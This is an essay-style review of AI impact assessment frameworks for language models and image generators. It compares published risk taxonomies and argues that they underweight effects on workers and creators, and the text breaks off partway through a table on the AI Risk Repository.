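# Impact assessment frameworks for language models and text-to-image systems: what they cover and what they miss

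## What an AI impact assessment is and whose impacts it can record

An AI impact assessment is a process for anticipating, examining and documenting the effects of an AI system on people and society. Government agencies, companies and researchers carry out these assessments before or after a system goes into use. The practice comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required agencies to write down a project's expected effects, and their reasons for choosing it, before going ahead. Lawmakers and companies later applied the idea to privacy, human rights, police technology and eventually software that makes or informs decisions.

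In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst defines an algorithmic impact assessment as a process the developer carries out before putting a system into use. The developer tries to foresee the harm the system could do, tests for that harm and investigates it, then records the findings and either publishes them or sends them to a regulator. According to Selbst, the two purposes are to make builders think about consequences while the design is still easy to change, and to leave a record of design decisions that courts, regulators and later lawmakers can use. He expects more from the record, because a firm that mainly wants to avoid liability can treat the thinking as a formality, but outsiders learn something even from half-hearted documentation.

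The term is also used more broadly than Selbst defines it. Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, requires certain deployers, the organisations that use a system, to carry out an assessment. Outside researchers also assess systems they neither built nor bought. The available evidence also depends on timing, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. Before release, assessors have only test results, design records and earlier cases. After release, they can trace what the system caused or try to imagine what would have happened without it.

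### Lists, procedures and evaluations

People use "impact assessment" loosely for three different things. The first is a list of risk categories, such as discrimination, misinformation or environmental harm. Well-known examples are the lists by Weidinger and colleagues for language models and by Bird and colleagues for image generators. An assessor can use a list to decide where to look, but it doesn't specify who should look, when, or what happens if they find something.

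*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed an assessment procedure for public agencies. An agency reviews a system before acquiring it and discloses its findings. A comment period follows, then a period in which people can challenge the agency, which must later renew the assessment. Almost none of this procedure depends on which harms the assessment lists. Here, a framework means the list of impact categories that an assessment follows, together with any procedure attached to it.

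An evaluation is a test or study that measures one property or effect of a system, such as how often a model repeats private details from its training data or how much electricity its training consumed. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluation to a standardised test and assessment to an essay exam. An evaluator fixes the criteria beforehand so that systems can be compared, whereas an assessor leaves the scope open and may find effects nobody had thought to measure. Both are needed, but they are easy to confuse in practice. A developer who has run ten tests for bias has done ten evaluations, but may never have asked whether bias is the main risk in the customer's intended use.

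AI impact assessments have no agreed format. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) cite a review that had found 38 distinct methods by 2021, with widely differing topics and layouts. They see growing agreement that an assessor should examine a specific use of a system. This approach is difficult to apply to language models and text-to-image systems.

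### Systems without a fixed use

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict missing or following words, and it writes by repeating such predictions. A text-to-image system produces a picture from a written description, using what it has learned from a large number of pictures and captions. Many current products do both. Their impacts are difficult to assess because their developers did not build them for a particular job.

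*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluating general-purpose models with evaluating older systems that do one thing. For a model that predicts which borrowers will repay, the developer can hold back some past loans from training, test the model on them and count the mistakes. The target is obvious, the range of inputs is limited, and another evaluator with the same data can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no such target, so evaluators instead measure broad abilities such as reasoning, using sets of questions that often look little like what people do with the model. Customers then adapt the model with further training or detailed instructions, which can markedly change its behaviour.

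The same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents or produce computer code. Children's stories raise concerns about unsuitable content and authors' rights, legal documents about invented facts and leaked client secrets, and code about security holes. Wang and colleagues conclude that studying the model apart from its uses cannot adequately reveal concrete harms.

That conclusion holds for some effects more than others. Reuel and colleagues point out that developers can report several social impacts without knowing the application, including energy use and the working conditions of the people who prepared the data. Those facts exist by the time training ends. Developers can only guess at the effects on readers, voters or illustrators, because these depend on who buys the system and what they do with it.

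### Roles and kinds of impact

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, supplies data for, uses, regulates or is affected by a system. Bird and colleagues sorted the stakeholders of text-to-image systems into six groups. The table keeps those six and adds data workers, because readers could confuse them with data sources. Data workers do a paid job, whereas data sources contribute work or records, often without knowing it. The right-hand column refers to an invented example, discussed later, of a regional newspaper that adopts a generator of text and images.

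| Role | Meaning | At the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs, builds or adapts the model or system | The AI company that sells the generator |
| Data source | Person or organisation whose work or records went into training | Illustrators, photographers, other publishers |
| Data subject | Person whom the data or the output describes or depicts | A councillor who appears in a generated story |
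| Data worker | Labels training data or reviews harmful content for pay | A contractor who sorted violent pictures for the AI company |
| User | Operates the system | Reporters and picture editors |
| Affected party | Feels the effects without operating the system | Readers, voters, freelancers who lose commissions |
| Regulator | Sets or enforces rules | A data protection authority |

These labels vary between publications. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) defines the "AI user" as whoever deploys and manages a system, so when a school takes the register with face recognition, the school is the user and its pupils are the "AI subjects". By that definition, the newspaper would be the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts any organisation that adapts a model as a developer, so a newspaper that retrained the generator on its own archive would become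 one. Anyone comparing two frameworks has to check how each defines "the user" before concluding that one of them left somebody out.

Impacts fall into three kinds according to how they reach people. A consumer impact affects someone as a user of a system or as an audience for its output. A societal impact affects groups, institutions or shared goods, such as elections, trust or the environment. An occupational impact affects a person through their work, including their income, tasks, professional standards and working conditions. Impacts can be good or bad, though most frameworks focus on harm.

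These kinds and roles overlap. An illustrator may use an image generator for rough sketches, find that its developer trained it on her published drawings, and lose a regular client to it. She is then a user, a data source and a displaced worker at once. An assessor who classes her only as a user will ask whether the tool works well for her, and may record that she is satisfied but not that the developer used her drawings or that she lost a client.

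### A newspaper adopts a generator

Suppose the newspaper uses its generator to draft sports results and summaries of council meetings, and to illustrate opinion pieces. Such a case would be ordinary. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) cites a 2023 survey in which 85 percent of responding news and media organisations had already experimented with generative AI.

Readers get more local coverage sooner, but they may also get a wrong score, an invented quotation, or a generated picture they mistake for a photograph. These are consumer impacts, and the newspaper can learn of some of them through complaints and corrections. If the invented quotation is attributed to the councillor, it damages her reputation whether or not she reads the paper. Her case fits the three kinds of impact badly because she isn't harmed as a consumer and the harm is personal. It becomes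 occupational if she loses her seat because of it.

The public at large includes people who have never read the newspaper. A false report about polling hours can spread through social media and keep some of them from voting. Over time, readers who have been misled by generated stories may come to distrust accurate ones. These effects are societal, and no single newspaper can measure them well because every other outlet also affects how much people trust the news.

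The generator changes the staff's work. Some reporters will be glad to hand over the sports results. But the publisher, having paid for speed, may expect more stories per shift, so a reporter who used to write three articles may have to check ten drafts that carry her name. She can check them properly and publish later than competitors, or skim them and risk missing errors. Having to make that choice is an occupational impact, even if nobody loses a job and no error is published.

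A survey of employees would miss freelance illustrators because they are not on the payroll. They lose work when editors stop commissioning them. Some may also recognise their own drawing style in the pictures that replaced theirs.

The data workers are even further removed from the newspaper. The contractor who sorted violent images did so before the newspaper bought the system, perhaps on another continent. An assessment that begins with the purchase will miss the effects on that contractor unless the assessor asks the AI company how it prepared its data and the company answers.

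An assessment that leaves out impacts on work also explains other impacts less well. If readers see more errors, one cause may be the reporter's ten drafts. An assessor who studies only the output will recommend a more accurate model, when the remedy might be fewer stories per shift. Participants in the study by Kieslich and colleagues similarly linked economic pressure to unchecked use of AI, although they were writing fiction about the future, not describing newsrooms they had observed.

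### How harms become impacts

Which of these effects a written assessment records is partly a matter of choice. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which institutions construct in order to act on harms. For example, the impact of a proposed factory might be the estimated difference it would make to the concentration of a pollutant in a river. The harm is illness, spoiled crops or a place where children can no longer swim, none of which the environmental assessor measures directly. Such stand-ins are unavoidable because an agency cannot order changes to a project based on something it has no way to describe. The danger is that a stand-in stops reflecting the harm while people still treat it as the harm itself.

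Metcalf and colleagues give the example of a human rights impact assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar. Critics accused the platform of playing a key part in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants followed the accepted method of working through a list of recognised rights. They reported an impact on the right to security, because accounts spreading hate speech might stay online, but according to Metcalf and colleagues they did not mention the refugee crisis.

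More careful measurement would not have closed this gap, because it came from which questions were asked. Metcalf and colleagues write that "what is asked is a function of who is doing the work of asking." At the newspaper, three honest assessors could describe three different impacts. The AI company would probably count factual errors per thousand generated sentences, because it has the tools to do so. The editor would count corrections and subscriptions. An illustrators' association would count commissions, and would then have to argue about the baseline, since freelance income can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

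Herdel and colleagues asked a language model to list uses of facial recognition and classify them under the EU's AI Act. The model classified more than half as high-risk or prohibited, and compliance experts judged its classifications 94.5 percent accurate. AI developers who had not seen the labels rated most of the uses as only slightly risky for society. This suggests that an assessment by developers alone would have flagged fewer of the uses as risky. It does not show that the developers were wrong, because the study involved just 12 developers and 13 compliance experts, and a legal category is not a measure of harm.

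A common remedy is to involve more people. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses the term "lay stakeholders" for people who experience the harms of AI in daily life but lack the technical knowledge or the power to change the systems, and it attributes biased risk assessments to their absence. Metcalf and colleagues also regard affected communities as experts on the harms they live with and say assessors should pay them for that expertise, but do not think these communities can carry out assessments alone. An illustrator, for example, knows what she has lost but cannot inspect the training data. The company can inspect the data but has reasons not to look closely, and a regulator can compel answers but has to know what to ask.

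Kieslich and colleagues apply this reasoning to generative AI and claim that the leading frameworks for language models and text-to-image systems concentrate on consumers and society. They also argue that asking content creators and developers brings out economic pressures and moral trade-offs at work. These two claims need different evidence. Reading the frameworks will show whether they list "employment", but assessors may never have examined a listed item, and the future harms workers fear may never occur.

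## Researchers' risk lists for language models and for image generators

The claim by Kieslich and colleagues is about two lists of risks. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks of language models, and *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) is a shorter, revised conference version of that list. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) describes 22 risks of image generators.

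Atoosa Kasirzadeh worked on both lists, and Bird and colleagues modelled the scope of theirs on Weidinger's. An omission shared by both lists is therefore weaker evidence about the field than the same omission by two unconnected groups would be.

### How DeepMind researchers drew up their list

The 2021 report had 23 authors, all of whom worked at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Three also had a university affiliation. They began in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people outside research groups and software companies could use a large language model at that time, so hardly any journalists or call-centre workers had used one.

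Weidinger and colleagues started with horizon-scanning workshops, in which participants try to spot problems before they occur. DeepMind researchers from several disciplines discussed what had already gone wrong with language models and what might go wrong later. They then reviewed the literature to understand each risk better and to look for any they had missed. They read work in gender studies, philosophy and political science, as well as tests of model safety, policy papers, reports by civil society organisations, and news articles.

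This method can find risks that people at an AI laboratory can imagine or that someone has already written about. It is less suited to finding problems in the daily routine of a job that none of these people has done. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They call their list a starting point, describe the report as a collaboration within their own organisation, and say they want to work with affected communities in future. In the 2022 version, they suggest extending the list through interviews and case studies.

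The researchers also wrote largely for people who build language models. The reader's guide to the 2021 report encourages them to focus on the risks closest to their own work, because they may be able to help solve those problems. A list with that purpose naturally gives the most space to harms that developers can reduce by changing the model.

### Six areas of risk

Weidinger and colleagues divide the 21 risks into six areas and explain how the harms in each area arise. The first area, discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, contains four risks that arise because a model reproduces the language it learned from. When researchers tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 percent of cases. Output that demeans or misrepresents a group in this way does representational harm. If an employer used the model to sort job applications, the same associations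 could also do allocational harm by denying members of the group a fair share of jobs or other resources. The area also covers insults and hate speech, answers that treat one kind of family as the only kind, and poor performance in some languages. Javanese, for example, has more than 80 million speakers, but nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled training data for it.

Information hazards are harms that come from true information. A model may repeat private details from its training data, infer them from other things it has learned, or reveal a business or military secret. The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and users sued its developer.

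The three misinformation risks are false statements in general, bad advice in fields such as medicine and law, and answers that lead a user to do something unethical or illegal. Weidinger and colleagues trace these risks to how models learn, which is by estimating how likely a piece of text is. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", although neither sentence implies it. The researchers also argue that a model that is right 99 percent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the more accurate model.

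Malicious uses are disinformation campaigns, fraud, computer code for attacks or weapons, and surveillance or censorship. Another risk area is conversation with systems that seem human. Users may trust such a system too much or tell it things they would otherwise keep private, and developers may reinforce stereotypes by giving every assistant a woman's name and voice.

The last area, automation, access and environmental harms, covers the energy and water that models consume, inequality and worse jobs, damage to creative economies, and unequal access to the benefits. Weidinger and colleagues describe these harms as more abstract and indirect than the others, and harder to forecast because they depend on the wider economy, but say this does not make them less pressing.

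The report illustrates almost every risk in the other five areas with a short invented exchange between a user and a model. In one, a user asks about a sudden headache and double vision, and the model attributes them to a hangover. The last area has no such exchanges because, as a footnote explains, question and answer is a poor format for expressing these risks. For example, a reporter's workload does not show up in anything the model writes.

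### Observed and anticipated risks

Weidinger and colleagues call a risk observed if there is already evidence of it in language models, and anticipated if there is no evidence yet but they think it likely enough to deserve attention. In 2021 they labelled 11 risks observed and 10 anticipated, and put both risks about work in the anticipated group.

In the 2021 report, each risk labeled "observed" comes with a standard note that the problem is well documented and needs a mitigation strategy. Each risk labeled "anticipated" comes with a note that further analysis is needed to find out when it would become a significant concern and how likely that is. A developer who followed these notes would start reducing toxic language, an observed risk, and continue studying job quality, an anticipated one.

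Anticipated risks also get less space in the 2022 version. Weidinger and colleagues discuss the harm, evidence and possible remedies for each observed risk under separate headings, but only outline the anticipated risks. They still give the total as 21, but the text lists 20 risks, ten observed and ten anticipated. They merged two risks from the 2021 version into others and split one in two.

Two labels changed between the versions. Unequal access went from observed to anticipated, and disinformation went from anticipated to observed. The evidence on disinformation hardly changed. In both versions the main examples are a student who used GPT-3 to write a convincing fake blog post and an experiment in which people found machine-written fake news hard to recognise. These examples show that a model can produce disinformation, but they do not document a disinformation campaign that used a model.

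The entry on creative economies rests on a similar demonstration, since people had already used a model to imitate well-known authors, but that risk stayed in the anticipated group. One reason to treat the two differently is that someone had tested whether readers could spot fake news, while the paper cites no such test of imitation fiction. Even so, the grouping depended on judgement as well as evidence, and "anticipated" in this list does not mean "improbable".

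### What the scope rules leave out

Weidinger and colleagues list only risks that arise when a model is in operation. They leave out earlier stages, including the working conditions of the people who label training data, and refer readers to other authors on those conditions. They exclude computer hardware supply chains and most of the environmental impact of training for the same reason.

The list's definition therefore excludes the newspaper's distant contractor, who sorted violent pictures before the generator went on sale. Limiting the scope is reasonable in a report that was already very long. But the rule leaves out an impact on work that DeepMind could have asked its own suppliers about. As Reuel and colleagues point out, a developer can report this impact without knowing how customers will use the model.

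Another rule excludes risks that depend on a specific application, such as a chatbot for psychotherapy, but makes an exception for conversational systems in general. Yet a model's effect on reporters depends on whether the newspaper uses it for sports results or investigations, and on how many drafts the editor expects per shift. Weidinger and colleagues do not apply the rule strictly, since they discuss customer service in some detail, but the rule discourages close description of any one occupation.

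The list also excludes models that combine language with pictures, so an assessor using it for the newspaper's generator would need another list for the illustrations.

### The two risks about work

One of the two entries on work is titled "Increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality". In it, Weidinger and colleagues write that language models might take over customer service, translation or programming, but they doubt, based on evidence from earlier technologies, that mass unemployment will follow soon. They cite US government projections of fewer customer service workers by 2029 but rapidly growing demand for translators despite better translation software. They consider a widening pay gap a greater danger, because the new technology might create a few well-paid jobs developing it and many badly paid ones checking its output.

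They then discuss the quality of the jobs that remain. Their evidence comes from factories and warehouses, where robots took over some dangerous and dull tasks but left some workers with a faster pace, tighter control and less contact with colleagues. They suggest that customer service workers might similarly spend more of their day monitoring and validating what a model produces. Their work would then resemble that of the reporter who used to write three articles and now checks ten drafts.

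Still, the argument is an analogy with industrial machines. It covers monotony, speed and loss of autonomy, harms that workers in almost any occupation could suffer. The entry does not discuss professional standards or what workers do when they cannot meet both the standard and the quota.

The 2022 version makes the same argument in two paragraphs. It leaves out the government projections and a more hopeful scenario in which employers train their staff for more valuable work and wages rise.

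The other entry, "Undermining creative economies", is about models producing substitutes for existing works. Copyright protects particular works but not the ideas in them. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a model could therefore produce a story or melody similar enough to an existing one to sell in its place without infringing copyright. They compare this to "patent-busting", in which a company sells a drug that works like a patented one without infringing the patent. They think the problem applies most strongly to literature, news articles and music, and possibly to scientific writing too. As evidence that models can imitate a style, they cite stories in the manner of Neil Gaiman and Terry Pratchett that somebody made with GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and posted on Reddit.

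They also mention that cheap substitutes could give more people access to educational and creative material, much as breaking a patent can make a medicine more widely available. They left this benefit out in 2022.

In this entry, Weidinger and colleagues consider whether creative work will still pay. They discuss a novelist only as someone with a product to sell, not how her working day might change or whether she agreed to let a developer train on her books. They treat the copying of protected text as a separate legal question that was still unsettled.

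Neither entry contains much that would help someone protect the workers concerned. In a summary table, Weidinger and colleagues list the loss of good jobs and damage to creative industries among the harms in this area. But the technical remedies beside them, more efficient training and a model design that looks up information in a separate store, are ways to save energy. The evidence in the same row is about the environment and the unequal distribution of benefits. In the main text they add economic policy, new skills for workers and monitoring of socioeconomic effects. These are sensible suggestions, but most are for governments and employers, who were not the report's main readers.

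### Who bears the 21 harms

The six areas group risks by how they arise. Testing whether the list concentrates on consumers and society requires sorting the same risks by who bears the harm, which Weidinger and colleagues did not do. The sorting below is new and is based on the names of the risks in the 2021 report.

| Who mainly bears the harm | Risks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Users and audiences | Toxic language; lower performance for some groups; false information; bad medical or legal advice; overreliance on human-like systems; exploitation of users' trust | 6 |
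| Particular people who need not be users | Leaks of private information; inference of private information; unethical or illegal acts that a model encourages; fraud and impersonation | 4 |
| Groups, institutions or the public | Stereotypes and discrimination; exclusionary norms; leaks or inference of sensitive information; disinformation; code for attacks or weapons; surveillance and censorship; stereotyped assistants; environmental harm; unequal access | 9 |
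| Workers and creators | Inequality and job quality; creative economies | 2 |

Fifteen of the 21 risks mainly affect consumers or society, and two mainly affect people through their work. The other four are personal harms, like the one done to the misquoted councillor.

Several placements are debatable. Toxic language can incite violence against a group as well as offend a user, and unequal access could count as a harm to would-be users. These changes would move risks between the upper rows but would not affect the last row. An assessor could bring the last row to three risks by counting discrimination as an occupational harm, since one of Weidinger and colleagues' examples is software that screens job applicants.

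The numbers also depend on how finely the list divides each subject. Misinformation has three entries, while unemployment, wages, income inequality and job quality share one, although they differ from one another at least as much as general misinformation differs from bad medical advice. Splitting that entry into four would make work account for five of 24 risks, without any new analysis. The count supports the claim about emphasis, but the content of the entries is better evidence.

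### A list for image generators

Bird and colleagues published their list two years later, when image generators were already popular. They mention that Stable Diffusion, one such generator, had ten million daily users. They based the list on published research and held no workshops.

Bird and colleagues began with eight papers. Five were about bias in training data or generated images, two were about deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos of people), and one was about the technology behind image generation. They used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic literature, to find related papers. The search returned more than 300, of which 43 contained a useful discussion of text-to-image systems. They found another 40 by hand, most of them technical.

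They had chosen three broad categories beforehand: discrimination and exclusion, harmful misuse, and misinformation and disinformation. They then derived the individual risks from the papers. Finally, they looked for gaps by comparing their results with research on other technologies and by asking which groups of people the literature had neglected. This last step let them include risks that nobody had studied in image generators.

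The discrimination and exclusion category contains nine risks, mostly forms of bias, such as pictures in which every software developer is a man. Harmful misuse contains six, including sexual images, violent content, and breaches of privacy and copyright. In one test that Bird and colleagues cite, more than 30 percent of the pictures a version of Stable Diffusion produced for prompts about girls as young as 12 were sexualised, compared with at most 11 percent for boys of any age. Misinformation and disinformation contains seven risks, from fake pictures of real people to political instability.

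Job replacement and loss of work for creatives ended up under discrimination and exclusion, beside racial and religious bias, because none of the eight starting papers was about work and none of the three categories was about economic effects. This placement makes some sense, since Bird and colleagues expect people who are already marginalised to lose the most income, but an assessor interested in jobs would probably not look there first.

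Bird and colleagues use "observed" differently from Weidinger. They call a risk observed if researchers have investigated it empirically, and anticipated if researchers have mainly predicted it. In their table, 15 of the 22 risks have at least one reference in the "observed" column. Three have references only in the "anticipated" column, and four have no references.

Both risks about lost jobs are listed as observed, but the evidence is thin. The only reference given for observed loss of work for creatives is a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues on how language models could affect the labour market. It is about potential effects and a different technology. For job replacement, the same paper is cited as evidence that the risk is anticipated. The evidence that job replacement has been observed is a *Harvard Business Review* article on how generative AI could disrupt creative work and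 a trade news report that jobs for game illustrators in China had fallen by 70 percent. Only the news report is about jobs already lost. Studies of artists' incomes came later.

The table can also understate the evidence for a risk. It has no reference for harm to the people who moderate a system's output before its release, although in the text Bird and colleagues cite press investigations of underpaid and distressed moderators. A reader who used the columns to decide which risks were real would treat lost creative work as established and harm to moderators as speculation, a ranking that the sources Bird and colleagues cite do not justify.

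### Counting the roles

Bird and colleagues name the stakeholders for every risk. They took four of their six groups from earlier research on explaining AI decisions and added two of their own, data sources and data subjects. The counts below show how often each group appears in their table.

| Role | Rows out of 22 | Whom the role includes |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 18 | Professional artists, designers and advertisers; hobbyists; people who make harmful images |
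| Affected parties | 17 | Creatives, marginalised groups, media audiences |
| Data subjects | 6 | People in the training images, including celebrities and sex workers |
| Regulators | 6 | Bodies that oversee AI companies and markets |
| Data sources | 4 | Artists and others whose images developers used for training |
| Developers | 4 | Technology companies, well-funded universities |

At first sight, this strongly supports Kieslich and colleagues. Twenty of the 22 rows list users, affected parties or both, and only four list the people who made the training images.

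However, the labels do not match the distinction between consumers and workers. "Users" includes designers and artists who generate pictures for a living, so the eighteen rows that name users are not all about consumers. "Affected parties" includes creatives who may never use a generator. The row on loss of work for creatives names data sources and users but not affected parties, although Bird and colleagues discuss creatives at length under that heading. An illustrator who loses a client could belong to any of the three groups.

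A role can also appear in a row for reasons other than harm. The row on job replacement includes regulators, although their jobs are not the ones being lost. Developers are in the row on miscommunication between cultures because Bird and colleagues think better training data could prevent it. In several rows on misinformation, users are partly the cause of the damage.

Counting the rows by subject is more informative. Four of the 22 deal mainly with paid work or creators' earnings: loss of work for creatives, job replacement, pre-release moderation and copyright infringement. That share is small but larger than in Weidinger's list, and the four rows cover a group of workers that Weidinger and colleagues excluded.

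### What Bird and colleagues add about work

Bird and colleagues go further in the text than in the table. They give the example of a game company that generates its visuals automatically instead of employing a team of artists, and mention that Marvel had used AI images in the opening credits of a series. They ask why anyone would pay an artist if they can freely generate pictures in her style. They also expect money to move from creative workers, among them women of colour, to technology companies run mostly by white men.

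Bird and colleagues extend the argument to people who appear in pictures for a living. Sex workers cannot control or profit from the use of their images in training data, and the researchers found a website that hosted image models trained on individual sex workers and celebrities. Companies that use generated images of people in advertisements may appear more diverse without paying anyone from the groups they depict.

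Bird and colleagues are more specific than Weidinger and colleagues about the use of artists' work. Developers often gave creators no chance to consent, and some systems reproduce training images almost exactly. In one study they cite, about 35 percent of the images that Stable Diffusion duplicated carried an explicit notice forbidding such use. Letting artists opt out helps only those who know that a developer has their work. Bird and colleagues also say that technical solutions cannot resolve job loss.

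Bird and colleagues remark that artists may feel compelled to use image generators to defend their livelihood and stay competitive, and that those unfamiliar with the technology may fall behind. This comes close to the occupational pressures that interest Kieslich and colleagues. In a footnote, they report that the head of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had expressed a similar sentiment. Bird and colleagues do not discuss what an artist would have to give up to compete, or how she might decide.

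They do recommend research that could fill the gap, namely case studies and interviews, especially with people whom image generators have already harmed.

### Depth and viewpoint

Both lists name lost work and harm to creators. Weidinger's also includes faster and more monotonous jobs, and Bird's includes moderators' distress and pressure on artists to adopt the tools. The two frameworks therefore don't ignore work, but the claim by Kieslich and colleagues is right about emphasis. The difference lies in how deeply the frameworks cover work and whose perspective they reflect.

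The difference in depth is clearest within Weidinger's list. On misinformation, Weidinger and her colleagues explain how training produces the problem, cite tests of actual models and propose changes to model design. On job quality, they offer an analogy with warehouse robots. Part of this gap was unavoidable in 2021, because workplaces using language models barely existed and nobody could cite studies of them. But separating observed risks from anticipated ones also meant that risks with little evidence received little discussion. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and other colleagues returned to the shortage of evidence and reviewed which risks researchers had actually evaluated.

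Both lists mostly describe what happens to workers. An employer replaces them, a model imitates them, or the pace of work increases. Neither list has an entry for the choice between speed and care that a reporter with ten drafts has to make. An assessor could easily add one called "professional standards", but would still have to ask reporters what they do when time runs out and what their editors expect.

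The missing viewpoint also affects remedies. Weidinger and colleagues trace risks to six points of origin. Four concern the model itself (its training data, robustness, training process and computing costs), and the other two are intentional use and access to applications. A publisher's decision to raise the number of stories per shift would have to count as intentional use, for which their example is surveillance tools. An assessor working through these six points would have little reason to ask about quotas.

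### Sorting by type of harm instead

These gaps may come from organising a list around one technology. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) instead covered algorithmic systems of all kinds, including search engines, facial recognition and hiring software, and sorted harms by type. In their view, a list for a single kind of model is of limited use to people whose product combines several kinds, as social media platforms do.

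They searched a database of computing literature, followed up citations and added reports by non-governmental organisations, which gave them 172 sources. From these they derived five types of harm:

- Representational harms are unjust portrayals of social groups, such as stereotypes.
- Allocative harms are unfair distributions of opportunities or resources. This is the same idea as Weidinger's allocational harm.
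- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups, who then have to make an extra effort or go without its benefits.
- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people or communities, for example through harassment.
- Social system harms affect society as a whole, for example by increasing inequality.

Here too, harms to workers have no type of their own. They fall mostly under allocative harms, as lost opportunities or economic loss. Some of the examples are more concrete than Weidinger's. Hiring software can rank men's applications above those of other candidates. Platforms use software that withdraws advertising income from videos because of words in their titles or descriptions, and Shelby and colleagues cite research that this disproportionately affects queer and trans creators and creators of colour. Researchers had already described these occupational harms,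 but in systems that did not generate text or images.

To illustrate economic loss in their table, however, Shelby and colleagues quote Weidinger's sentence about models that harm artists by capitalising on their ideas. Weidinger and colleagues had labelled that risk "anticipated", but the label is missing from the table, so a reader could easily take the sentence as a report of something that had happened. The same problem can arise whenever researchers build one list from others, as they later did for the AI Risk Repository, a large database of such lists.

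Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their literature review concentrated on academic publications, so its citations do not reflect the advocacy of affected communities. They think there may be many harms that scholars have not yet recognised, and they warn that a taxonomy like theirs can draw its users' attention away from harms it omits.

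## Expert workshops and merged lists of risks

Researchers can consult experts from more kinds of organisation, or merge existing lists, to broaden their lists of risks without surveying the public.

### Thirty experts and two workshops

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues brought together thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government for *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). In one workshop, the experts discussed how generative systems for text, images, video and audio might affect people, and drew up categories of social impact. In another, they considered how to evaluate each category, collected existing tests and discussed what those tests miss.

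Participants chose whether to sign the result. Eighteen signed the June 2023 version, and a later version has 31 authors. Eight of the 18 worked for AI companies or company laboratories, including four at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the others worked at universities and research institutes. None of the 18 listed a union, newsroom or artists' association as an affiliation, although anonymous participants might have come from one. The group was far more varied than the DeepMind team behind Weidinger's first list, but the 18 all appear to build or study AI.

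Seven of the categories concern a base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for it:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- disparate performance, where a system works worse for some groups
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- data and content moderation labour

Five more categories concern people and society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. An evaluator has to study these where people use the system. Some subjects appear in both halves. Privacy, for example, covers data protection in a base system and people's sense of self in society.

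The main addition from Solaiman's group is the labour behind the model, which Weidinger's list excluded and Bird's treated only briefly. The group made this labour one of seven things to evaluate in any base system, so an assessor at the newspaper would have a reason to ask the AI company about the contractor who sorted violent pictures. Solaiman and colleagues also point out that people who read hateful output to test a model may suffer serious psychological harm, as content moderators do.

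Labour and creativity also get their own heading, which they had in neither earlier list. Solaiman's group considered only risks that researchers had already documented or that follow directly from current methods, and left out existential risk. Because the list has no "anticipated" group, it gives developers no reason to put off dealing with harms to workers until more evidence arrives.

However, the division into two halves can cause a similar delay, because evaluators can't study a reporter's workload until a newspaper has adopted the system. Reuel and colleagues later audited published evaluations using only the seven base-system categories, so the audit left out labour and creativity.

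### How the AI Risk Repository merges lists

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of risks that the team copied from existing lists. Most of the team work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland. The database's first version had more than 700 risks from 43 documents, according to an announcement by CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory. The March 2026 version has 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

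The team began in April 2024 by searching a database of academic publications and seven servers for preprints, papers that authors post before peer review. Together with references, citing papers and experts' suggestions, the search produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers labelled a sample for relevance, and software used their labels to rank the rest by likely relevance. The reviewers stopped after screening 7,945 records, when long runs contained nothing useful. They assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and readers have since recommended another 122, and the team has added 31 of them.

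The search found only 21 of the 74 documents. Another 13 came from following citations, and 40 from recommendations. The collection therefore depends heavily on who knows about the project and which lists they think of.

The team included only documents that proposed their own classification of risks and covered more than one sector and location. It rejected documents that were not in English or that dealt with a single category of risk or a very specific tool, such as the image generator DALL-E. These rules are reasonable for a general reference work, but they exclude the studies most likely to describe a particular occupation in detail. A classification of risks in newsrooms, for example, would be excluded because it covers only one sector. Bird and colleagues' list of risks from image generators is also not among the 74 documents.

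### What the 1,725 entries contain

The team copied each risk word for word, and a coder then assigned it to whichever of 24 subdomains seemed most relevant. The coders could place 1,506 of the risks. The table shows the five subdomains mentioned in the most documents, the four mentioned in the fewest, and the three that cover employment, creative work and the environment.

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
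|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
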